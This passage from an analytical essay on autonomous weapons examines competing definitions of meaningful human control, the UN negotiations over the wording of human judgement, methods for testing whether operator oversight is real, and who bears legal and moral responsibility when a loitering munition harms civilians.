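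Hua, by contrast, finds it "far from clear" that the duty sets any minimum level of human control over a learning weapon. In Hua's view, requiring a person to approve every attack, or to always be able to override the weapon, could lead to more civilian deaths if the weapon were better at avoiding harm than the person. Hua would rely instead on Schuller's test of reasonable predictability and require designers to make compliance as likely as they can.

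The word "constant" gives Norway's position some support, but it describes care, and good preparation can be a form of care. Hua's argument depends on a weapon that predictably spares civilians better than people can, and the earlier tests of image recognition in unfamiliar places give little reason to assume that such a weapon exists. For this munition, constant care would at least mean watching the video while there is a link and stopping the search if the area fills with refugees.

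### Whether the law already requires a human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that humanitarian law implicitly requires human judgement. He reasoned that legal rules are always incomplete, so someone has to interpret them in situations their drafters did not foresee and be able to answer for the interpretation. In his view, an automated process cannot do this. Heyns wrote in the 2013 UN report that proportionality is widely understood to involve "distinctively human judgement", since it relies on ideas such as common sense, good faith and the reasonable commander. Heyns was more cautious than Asaro about the future and left open how far programmers could translate these ideas into software.

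The ICRC agrees that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. It told the UN talks in September 2026 that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. It does not claim that a person must steer or watch the weapon throughout.

Schmitt and the US government interpret the same text as requiring much less. Schmitt argues, as with distinction, that a weapon that cannot assess proportionality can still be lawful where there are no civilians to harm. According to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, the United States said that no treaty or customary rule requires human control. Australia agreed that control is only a means of complying with the law. The United Kingdom accepted that humanitarian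 law has no explicit rule on human control, but considered such control essential for compliance.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. In September 2026 the United States listed three measures it considers always necessary under the rules on attacks: use within a responsible chain of command and control, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. A person who carries these out properly has made much of the judgement that the ICRC wants. The United States differs mainly on what happens after launch. It would require people to monitor the weapon and suspend or cancel an engagement only as far as feasible, and sometimes neither monitoring nor intervention is feasible. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, told the 2025 consultation that the user must assess proportionality at the time of a specific attack and not long before.

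Israel went further than the United States. It said at the September talks that humanitarian law does not require a "human determination" and asked for a text about the legal outcome, not about how people reach it. This fits the rule of proportionality badly. As the Amiriyah bombing shows, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what somebody could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how it turned out, so a text that left out who has to form that expectation would leave out part of the test. Israel could reply that officers form it when they approve a weapon and set its limits, long before any particular launch. That might be enough for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but an officer who sets a munition's limits months before an attack cannot know who will be living in a village by then.

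The Protocol's text therefore supports requiring people to judge each attack, at least for the states it binds. It gives much weaker support to requiring that they be able to intervene until the last second, which would rule out many missiles and shells that armies have used for decades. How far the law supports anything between these two requirements depends heavily on what counts as an attack and what is feasible. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, said on September 4 that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript.

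### The dispute over "anticipated"

Much of this disagreement came up in the UN talks, in an argument over the word "anticipated". The chair's text of September 1 said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that using the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Singapore wanted to keep the word because the legal standard is, in the wording of the UN transcript, "prospective and not of perfect prediction". That morning, in a debate about which weapons the text should cover, Singapore had pointed out that users can set a weapon's parameters but cannot determine the weather or what the enemy will do.

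Singapore is right about the law, since the Protocol also uses "anticipated" for military advantage. But the word by itself could describe whatever a careless commander had in mind. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate, which would bring the text closer to the test in the Galić case. The United Arab Emirates wanted decisions to be made "taking into account" the anticipated effects rather than "on the basis of" them. Its wording is looser and would allow other considerations into the decision.

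Being able to anticipate a weapon's effects can also be a condition for using it at all. Under the UN group's draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), states were to ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. The July 2026 draft would have prohibited use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as humanitarian law requires, a provision that the ICRC called essential. A commander who sent the munition over snow-covered villages might honestly anticipate no civilian deaths and still fail this condition, because nobody had the evidence to predict its effects there.

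Ireland wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which is impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the wording meant only that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. On Norway's reading, the crew of a ship's gun would not have to make a new decision about each incoming missile. But the commander of a munition that searches for two hours would have time to make a new decision, and would need either a communications link to act on it or a search short enough that no new decision was needed.

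## Meaningful human control as a set of practical conditions

Definitions of meaningful human control try to specify what a commander must know before launching a weapon and be able to do afterwards. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) credits the phrase to the British NGO Article 36, which used it in a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy on autonomous weapons. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) cites an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02 that already used the phrase, but it was Article 36 that proposed it as a legal requirement.

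The NGO Article 36 starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is happening, is not really in control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates the second premise with an example from Asaro, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

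The first premise alone rules out very little, because a person activates every autonomous weapon. The second premise rules out arrangements in which human control is only nominal, but it does not specify how much understanding is enough.

People also disagree about what has to be under control. The NGO asked for control over "individual attacks", but UNIDIR observed in 2014 that others were dropping that phrase and speaking of control over weapon systems or their critical functions. The difference matters because gunners can control an attack by choosing where and when to fire, but cannot control the shell in flight.

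### The main definitions

Most definitions list practical conditions, though some philosophers ask instead whether a system responds to human reasons. The NGO's 2013 paper had three conditions, which Horowitz and Scharre summarise as adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, expanded these into four "key elements":

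- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action "and a potential for timely intervention";
- "accountability to a certain standard".

Moyes, who runs the NGO, and Roff, a political scientist, want armed forces to build these elements into the design of weapons, their use in each attack, and the investigation of what went wrong. They say timely intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Where a weapon is faster than people, the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", so a timer that disarms a munition might count as intervention.

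Horowitz and Scharre started with weapons already in use. They were responding partly to stricter standards proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can stop a stone once it has been thrown. They thought a standard that armed forces had rarely met would be of little help in identifying what autonomy changes.

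Their own definition has three components. Operators must make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons". They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Designers, testers and trainers must have done their work well enough to give operators effective control. The definition does not require operators to be able to recall the weapon.

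The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes five levels of control according to who selects the target. In the version used by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who slightly changed the last two, they are:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
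5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

These levels are a scale. Somebody still has to decide which level is enough for a given weapon.

In the 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues set a two-part test. Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where they use it, and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. To meet the test, they can combine the three groups of measures described earlier: limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision. If one group is weak, the others have to be stronger. At a workshop in Stockholm, experts applied these measures to invented scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found no single combination that suited them all.

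Supervision can take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

N(people) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and five such drones would need 11. An army that bought autonomous drones to save on staff would lose much of the saving.

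In their report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human controller three roles. The controller is a fail-safe who prevents malfunctions from harming civilians, someone who can be held accountable if the weapon's use breaks the law, and a moral agent who makes the decisions about people's lives. They doubt that one formula can secure all three roles for every weapon, so they propose "if-then" rules that set one of Sharkey's levels of human control based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works.

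Their default is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. Level 3 could be enough for targets people had already chosen during planning, or in places such as the high seas where a person had confirmed there were no civilians. Level 4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive systems. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control. A weapon's ability to loiter, swarm, or learn how to make decisions would be a strong reason to require level 1 or 2.

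The table compares what each definition requires and whether it deals with unanticipated effects through foresight before the attack or intervention during it.

| | Operator | Weapon | Setting | Foresight or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Understands the aim, the weapon and the context; acts while the information is current; is accountable | Predictable, reliable and transparent; fails safely | Known well enough to predict the outcome | Both, and another system may intervene |
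| Horowitz and Scharre | Makes an informed, conscious decision and can judge its lawfulness; is trained | Designed and tested for effective control | No fixed limits, but the operator must know enough about it | Mainly foresight |
| Sharkey's levels | Ranges from choosing every target to choosing none | No condition | No condition | Intervention, by choice, approval or veto |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Is reasonably certain of the effects; supervises where necessary | Limits on targets, area, time and effects; fail-safes | Civilians absent or kept out where possible | Both, in a mix that depends on the case |
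| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Normally chooses each target; may only approve or veto under agreed exceptions | Gives operators information and reasons they can understand | Presence of civilians, friendly forces and enemy machines helps set the level | Mainly intervention |

### A ship's missile defence

All five approaches can accommodate a ship's gun that, once the crew switches it on, fires automatically at fast objects heading for the ship. Horowitz and Scharre count such systems as controlled because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system, and can switch it off. They note that at least 30 countries had supervised defensive systems of this kind by 2015. Roff and Moyes could accept the gun because its behaviour is predictable and an automatic safeguard can intervene when people are too slow. The gun is at level 4 on Sharkey's scale, which Amoroso and Tamburrini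 allow for defences such as the American Phalanx gun. Boulanin and colleagues recognise that people cannot supervise well at this speed, and would compensate with stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. ICRAC's 2014 standards, by contrast, would rule the gun out because its crew has no time to deliberate about each missile.

The reasons matter once the crew uses the gun for something else. If they turn it on small boats near a harbour, Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception no longer applies, because it covers only protection against incoming projectiles. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the crew knew enough about the boats. Purely defensive use can also be unsafe. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were defending troops against missiles. A good exception for Patriot would have had to account for nearby friendly aircraft, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's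 "where" conditions allow for this.

### The loitering munition

The definitions differ most on the munition that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours. If there are villages in the area, the commander lacks control under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, because nobody can say who will be near the vehicle when the munition strikes. In an empty desert, the same commander could have control even without a radio link, because Horowitz and Scharre regard some "fire and forget" weapons as under effective control.

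The two-hour search also does poorly on Roff and Moyes' elements, because a large area and a long duration make the outcome harder to predict, though Roff and Moyes set no numerical limit. The cautious reviewer's version, limited to 4 square kilometres and 15 minutes, with a recent inspection and a working link, would probably meet their conditions and those of Boulanin and colleagues. Boulanin and colleagues would accept an unsupervised anti-vehicle weapon in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits gave the user enough certainty.

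On Sharkey's scale, the munition is at level 4 while the operator can stop it. Jamming would drop it to level 5, so a commander cannot promise level 4 for the whole flight.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject even the reviewer's version, because the munition loiters and picks its own target. They discuss a similar weapon, the British Brimstone missile, which can search for a target inside a box set by its operator. It cannot loiter, so an operator who fires it into an empty box wastes it. They call it a borderline case but still refuse to exempt it, because the missile selects the final target. They also note that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let crews select targets by laser, since the autonomous version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

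The dispute comes from different ideas of what control is for. If its purpose is to keep attacks lawful, and only enemy vehicles are in the box, it makes little difference to civilians which vehicle the missile hits. But if its purpose is to ensure that a moral agent decides about each life, the commander has left part of that decision to software, however accurately they foresaw the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow that limits can be tight enough to make every targeting decision traceable to a person, and give the example of munitions fired at a particular line of tanks that an operator has already identified.

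### Approving a target every few seconds

Finally, suppose that software proposes a target every five seconds and nothing fires until an operator approves. This is level 3 on Sharkey's scale, so the operator formally has more control than the ship's crew at level 4. But the operator must make 720 decisions an hour. If a proper check takes one minute, the unit would need 12 people checking at once, or it would leave 11 of every 12 proposals unexamined.

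Boulanin and colleagues write that if people merely rubber-stamp a machine's proposals, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. This case also fails the NGO's second premise. Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject it for targets that the software had just identified among civilians, because those targets require level 1 or 2. Even where they allow level 3, they would require the machine to provide an explanation that the operator could understand.

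Horowitz and Scharre's verdict is less certain. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and must rely entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot knows the weapon and the wider situation. So an operator who had studied a small area all morning might make a real decision about a vehicle already under observation in five seconds. It is hard to believe anyone could do this 720 times an hour with unfamiliar targets.

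Sharkey's levels describe a person's role in the process, but not whether the person contributes anything useful. A treaty whose only requirement was human approval would permit this arrangement but forbid the ship's gun.

### Whether the term is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre themselves worried that without a clear definition, meaningful human control would be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". At best, it would shift the debate to what "meaningful" means. At worst, it would give the false impression that governments had solved a problem and lead them to adopt bad policies. Crootof had a related concern in a 2016 article that called for "a meaningful floor", a minimum that every interpretation of the phrase would have to meet.

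Amoroso and Tamburrini, citing Crootof, mention the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control", which may help governments with different positions find common ground. The NGO Article 36 argues that critics focus too much on the word "meaningful". It says "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on the control they wanted, and that it meant the phrase to start that discussion. UNIDIR adds that treaties on the law of war leave other important terms undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering".

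These are good reasons to start a negotiation with the phrase, but weaker reasons to adopt it as the final wording. Roff and Moyes concede that it may be difficult to specify how much predictability, information or accountability is enough. Undefined terms can work if someone with authority interprets them, as the judges in the Galić case did for proportionality. Nobody with such authority has interpreted meaningful human control, and two governments could both endorse it while disagreeing about whether the munition is lawful.

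Participants in the UN talks now mostly refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the change of wording has not removed the difficulty. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) finds wide agreement that people must exercise something like this and considerable disagreement about what it involves.

### Whether one person can hold the control

Another objection is that the definitions focus on the wrong stage of the process. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, emphasises that armed forces spread their decisions over a long process with many participants. Horowitz and Scharre describe a planned air strike in which lawyers, staff and commanders choose and approve the target, and the pilot flies to it, relying largely on sensors and computers to find and hit it. Someone who examined only the last few seconds might conclude that nobody was in control,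 even though many people had considered the target for days.

The Dutch government used similar reasoning for what it called the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for a known target at a known place, such as a bridge, but reject it for targets that a weapon finds after launch, because the planners never considered those particular vehicles or the people beside them. Boulanin and colleagues also hold that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace judgement about a specific attack when the weapon is used. Roff and Moyes add that someone at the tactical level has to judge each attack, so orders from senior commanders are not enough.

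So Ekelhof is right about where to look, but dividing the work can leave gaps. Suppose an engineer tests the munition, a lawyer approves it for farmland, a planner draws the search area and an operator launches it. Each may do a careful job and still assume somebody else has checked whether a school inside the area has reopened. Boulanin and colleagues caution that dividing roles should strengthen users' power over the weapon rather than weaken it.

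Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and propose replacing control with command. They think "control" implies simple machines and micromanagement. Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. Commanders set the purpose, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and trust subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

This fits how many Western armies say they operate, and a commander with hundreds of drones could hardly direct each one. But mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose of their orders, and the munition in the example does not. Hepworth and colleagues recognise that the comparison has limits, and answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of the principles. For now, "command" is a better description of the freedom a commander might want to give a machine than of how to make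 that freedom safe.

### Whether control is only nominal

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2021) doubts that people can have meaningful control over weapons that use AI to find targets. Schwarz argues that technologies influence what users notice and which actions they consider, contrary to the common view of weapons as neutral tools that do whatever their users want. For example, an operator looking at a screen of "objects of interest" chooses from a list that software has already made, in a format that designers built for speed.

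According to Schwarz, AI-supported targeting makes this influence much stronger. The software processes more data than a person can, much faster, and by methods that even its engineers may be unable to follow. The US Army, for example, wanted its ATLAS system for armoured vehicles to help crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they could manually, though it stressed that a person would still decide whether to fire. Schwarz argues that such systems gradually remove people's opportunity to make moral decisions. Keeping an operator, or training one better, would not restore that opportunity if the system was built for speed.

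This objection is serious when an operator approves a target every five seconds, and the failures of air-defence crews under time pressure support it. It is less convincing when a commander spends a day deciding whether to send a munition over empty farmland. The commander also relies on maps and images that software may have processed, but has time to question them, send out another drone or cancel the attack.

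Amoroso and Tamburrini also answer that, except in some defensive cases, a control requirement would tie the pace of attacks to human thinking and reaction times, so armies would have to slow their systems down. This would deal with the problem of speed, but an army that believed its enemy would not slow down would be under pressure to break the rule. Software would also still influence what operators see.

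### Making control testable

Evidence can partly settle whether human control in a particular unit is nominal. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that testers should not treat human oversight as a yes-or-no property. They studied command software that can pursue goals through many steps, and warn that if officers approve almost every recommendation, the software is effectively making the decisions. They want armed forces to record how often operators reject recommendations, and why.

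The approval rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and the operator rejects only 0.1% of its proposals, the operator is catching at most one error in 20. But if the software is wrong 0.1% of the time, the same rejection rate could mean the operator is catching every error. Testers therefore need to know which proposals are wrong.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a way to test human review of AI agents in finance, where firms also rely on human approval. Testers record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also insert proposals that look harmless but contain material errors, and count how many the reviewers catch. The testers block these proposals before they can do any damage.

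A military version could use false targets in a simulator. By the same statistics as for weapon trials, an operator who caught all 59 planted errors would show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. If testers planted an error in only one of every 50 proposals, to keep the work realistic, the operator would have to review 2,950 proposals. At one every five seconds, this would take just over four hours, long enough to include some of the boredom of a real shift. The result would still apply only to errors like the planted ones.

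People may also feel in control when they are not. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines measurements of how drivers behave in partly automated cars with questionnaires and interviews. It compares driving in which the driver and the car steer together with driving in which they take turns. The same method could identify weapon operators who are confident in their supervision but catch few errors.

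*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a single score for human control over cyber weapons. It gives weights of 0.25 each to understanding the system and predicting its actions, 0.30 to overriding it, and 0.10 each to having time to intervene and being able to audit its decisions afterwards. The paper calls the weights illustrative and reports finding no published study that could justify a particular set.

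The main problem with such a score is that high marks on some items can offset a failure on another, and changing the weights would not fix this. If testers rate each item from 0 to 1, a system with full marks for everything except time to intervene scores 0.90, even though an override is useless to an operator who has no time to use it. Requiring a minimum mark for each item would be safer, because a high mark for audit could no longer make up for having no chance to stop an attack.

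These proposals are at an early stage, and most come from outside weapons testing. Richard and colleagues did not assess how well people can supervise the military software they studied, which they say would require experiments with human subjects and a stable record of the software's performance to compare with operators' trust.

Planted errors test whether people can intervene, so armies would need another test for definitions of control based on foresight. For instance, commanders in an exercise could write down before each launch what the munition might hit and who might be nearby, and testers could count the strikes that fell outside those predictions. A low count would be evidence of the informed decisions that Horowitz and Scharre require, but it would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a person to choose the target even if the commander's predictions are always right.

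## Responsibility for unforeseen harm, and control as responsiveness to human reasons

Suppose a loitering munition dives at a school bus and kills 20 children. The commander expected it to hit an air-defence vehicle, engineers had tested it, and a lawyer had approved it. If all of them took reasonable care, it is hard to say who did wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a "responsibility gap", and fear of such gaps is one reason people want meaningful human control.

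*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision to others, no official who explains it to the public, or nobody who was aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. These problems need different remedies. For example, if an autonomous munition harms a child, a good record of its flight could show the parents why it happened without identifying anyone to blame, and convicting the commander could still leave them without an explanation.

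### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that the gap makes some autonomous weapons wrong to use at all. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. No sensor failed and nobody gave a confusing order. The machine had its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

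1. An army fights justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a machine really chooses its own targets, people cannot fairly hold its programmers, its commander or the machine itself responsible for those choices.
3. It is therefore unethical to send such machines to war.

Sparrow argues that someone must be answerable for killing in war because the enemy is owed respect. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, since courts cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit.

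Sparrow then rules out each candidate. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If the machine learns from experience, it will make choices they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander is the natural choice if the weapon is merely unreliable, as with artillery shells that sometimes land off target. But if orders only influence what the machine chooses, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the commander for the choice. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

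Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to fully control but too immature to bear responsibility. An army that used such machines would be unfair either to their victims, if it held nobody responsible, or to its officers, if it punished them for what they could not control.

The argument covers less than its title suggests. Sparrow said in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The loitering munition has fixed software and a narrow target profile, so it is much closer to those long-range weapons than to the imagined aircraft. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) gives the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings more credit than critics usually do, although Sparrow still finds such weapons ethically troubling.

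### Whether someone must answer for every death

People already tolerate some deaths for which nobody is to blame. An airliner can crash despite good design and maintenance, and few conclude that flying is wrong. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war too, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. The comparison with flying is also imperfect, because passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, while the children on the bus neither chose the risk they faced nor benefited from it.

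The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that a human soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank also commits no crime, so the gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, with nobody culpable for 20 of the deaths, while autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 40, with nobody culpable for 30. The gap would be larger by Heller's measure, but 60 fewer civilians would die. Sparrow's first premise would still count against the autonomous weapons, because nobody would be culpable for three-quarters of the deaths they caused. If the figures are reliable, that conclusion is difficult to accept, so the premise is better treated as a strong reason to keep people answerable than as an absolute condition.

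Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can get such figures. Armies publish little about how often people attack the wrong target, and people and machines often cause an error together, as when a programmer chooses the training labels, software nominates a target, and an officer accepts it. Bo agrees that the law already holds no one responsible for many civilian deaths, but sees this as a failing to correct, not a standard for new weapons. Calling something a "mistake" can hide faults in how an army chooses its targets.

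### Whether nobody can be responsible

Sparrow's second premise relies on a demanding sense of "autonomous". According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), philosophers use the word for a capacity that responsibility and personhood depend on, but a machine can be autonomous in the technical sense without having that capacity. The munition only matches images to a profile, and has no aims that could displace the commander's. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

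If the munition is only a device, the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever decided to use it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon had a choice and could at least foresee that it might make errors. That makes the commander answerable for launching it, but not always blameworthy. Every driver can foresee that driving might kill someone, and people blame the driver for a death only if the risk was unreasonable. A commander who launched the munition over an inspected, empty field took a small risk, while one who launched it over a town without any test results took a large one. If the risk was reasonable and the munition hit a bus anyway, nobody is to blame still, as with any other accident.

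In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for the machines in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who did so could owe the parents an explanation and an apology, and could resign. Because the general volunteered, this would be less unfair than picking a culprit afterwards. But a criminal court could not convict on the promise alone, because prosecutors would still have to prove what the general did and knew.

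Responsibility can also be shared. The engineers may have omitted buses from their tests, the reviewer may have missed the omission, and the commander may have searched too large an area. Each could deserve some blame even though none of them caused the deaths alone. The danger is that each blames somebody else. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe air strikes after which the targeting staff blame the commander's demands and the commander blames the intelligence.

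Few people defend holding the machine responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that nobody would be a fit subject of punishment. Even if philosophers conclude that future robots can be punished, there is no point in punishing a munition that has already exploded.

### What a criminal court would have to prove

Careless killing is not necessarily a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), the relevant crime is *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause a consequence, such as a death, or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness, in which a person foresees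 a risk of harm and accepts it, and that the court followed this reading in the Katanga case.

Other courts have accepted recklessness. Protocol I makes "wilfully" attacking civilians a grave breach if the attack causes death or serious injury. In Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A commander who knew that the munition often confused buses with air-defence vehicles, and launched it near a school anyway, might therefore be guilty by the tribunal's standard but not by the ICC's.

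Large numbers of launches make the ICC's standard harder to apply. Suppose the commander knows that each munition has a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A single launch creates only a risk, but over 50 independent launches the chance of at least one such hit is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that each launch was a separate attack aimed at a military vehicle. The outcome of a criminal trial could therefore depend on the same dispute over what counts as one attack.

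Even a recklessness standard would miss many cases. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises a 2021 article by Bo, which found that even lower standards of intent would often not be met when people and machines select targets together, partly because the machine changes what people are aware of. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and an operator who trusts the software too much may not be aware of any.

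An operator might see the bus on the video and do nothing. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* discusses a nearly identical case, in which a weapon meant for tanks attacks a bus full of civilians. Some legal systems treat failing to prevent a harm as equivalent to causing it, if the person had a duty to act. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), this reasoning seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result. It therefore fits Protocol I's crimes, which require death or injury, better than the Rome Statute's, which prohibit directing the attack whether or not it hurts anyone. The operator must also be able to stop the dive. An army could protect its operators from prosecution by giving them no radio link, which is a good reason to examine the decision to launch without one.

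Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, military commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the rule requires a crime by someone under the commander, and a munition cannot commit one. The rule would apply to a general who learned that a unit was deliberately sending munitions at buses and let it continue, but not if the munition hit a bus because of a software error that nobody in the unit intended or expected. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm.

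Bo found no prosecutions for war crimes involving autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting as of May 2025, so courts have not tested how the rules apply to these systems. The table shows how the rules would probably apply if the munition hit the bus.

| What happened | War crime by an individual | Breach by the state |
|---|---|---|
| The commander wanted to hit the bus | Yes | Yes |
| The commander was virtually certain that the munition would hit civilian vehicles | Arguably, even under the Rome Statute | Yes |
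| The commander knew of a serious risk and accepted it | Possibly under the Galić standard, but probably not at the ICC | Yes |
| The commander carelessly overlooked the risk | No, though national or military law may punish negligence | Yes |
| The operator saw the bus, could have stopped the dive and did nothing | Depends on intent and on how the court treats omissions | Yes |
| Everyone took all feasible precautions | No | Disputed |

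### Why a state can be responsible when nobody is guilty

A state can break international law even if none of its officers has a guilty mind. Under the rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that it therefore makes no difference whether a soldier or a machine carried out an attack, as long as the state's military fielded the machine.

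Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the ban on attacking civilians when its forces hit them by mistake. Abhimanyu Jain argues that it does not if the mistake was honest and reasonable. Gaeta and Bo, in *Introduction*, the opening article of the journal issue that includes Jain's, are not fully convinced. They point out that none of the ban's express exceptions covers mistakes, and that error is not on the general list of circumstances that excuse a state's wrongful act. On their reading, the state would owe reparation for the bus even if everyone had been careful, whereas on Jain's it would owe none. Their reading fits autonomous weapons better, because the state chooses the weapon, pays for its testing and benefits from its use, while the children's families can do nothing to reduce the risk.

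The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for the harm their autonomous weapons cause without anyone having to prove a crime. States sometimes pay for harm without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. Payment helps families and gives states a reason to buy safer weapons. But it punishes nobody, and a rich state might treat it as a cost of war. It also does not guarantee an explanation, since a state may keep its evidence secret, as the Pentagon has done with its investigation of the Minab strike.

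### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Courts and compensation deal with harm after it happens. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead tried to prevent a responsibility gap from arising by defining the kind of control that would justify holding people responsible. Their definition starts from a philosophical theory about when people are responsible for their own actions, not from a list of practical conditions.

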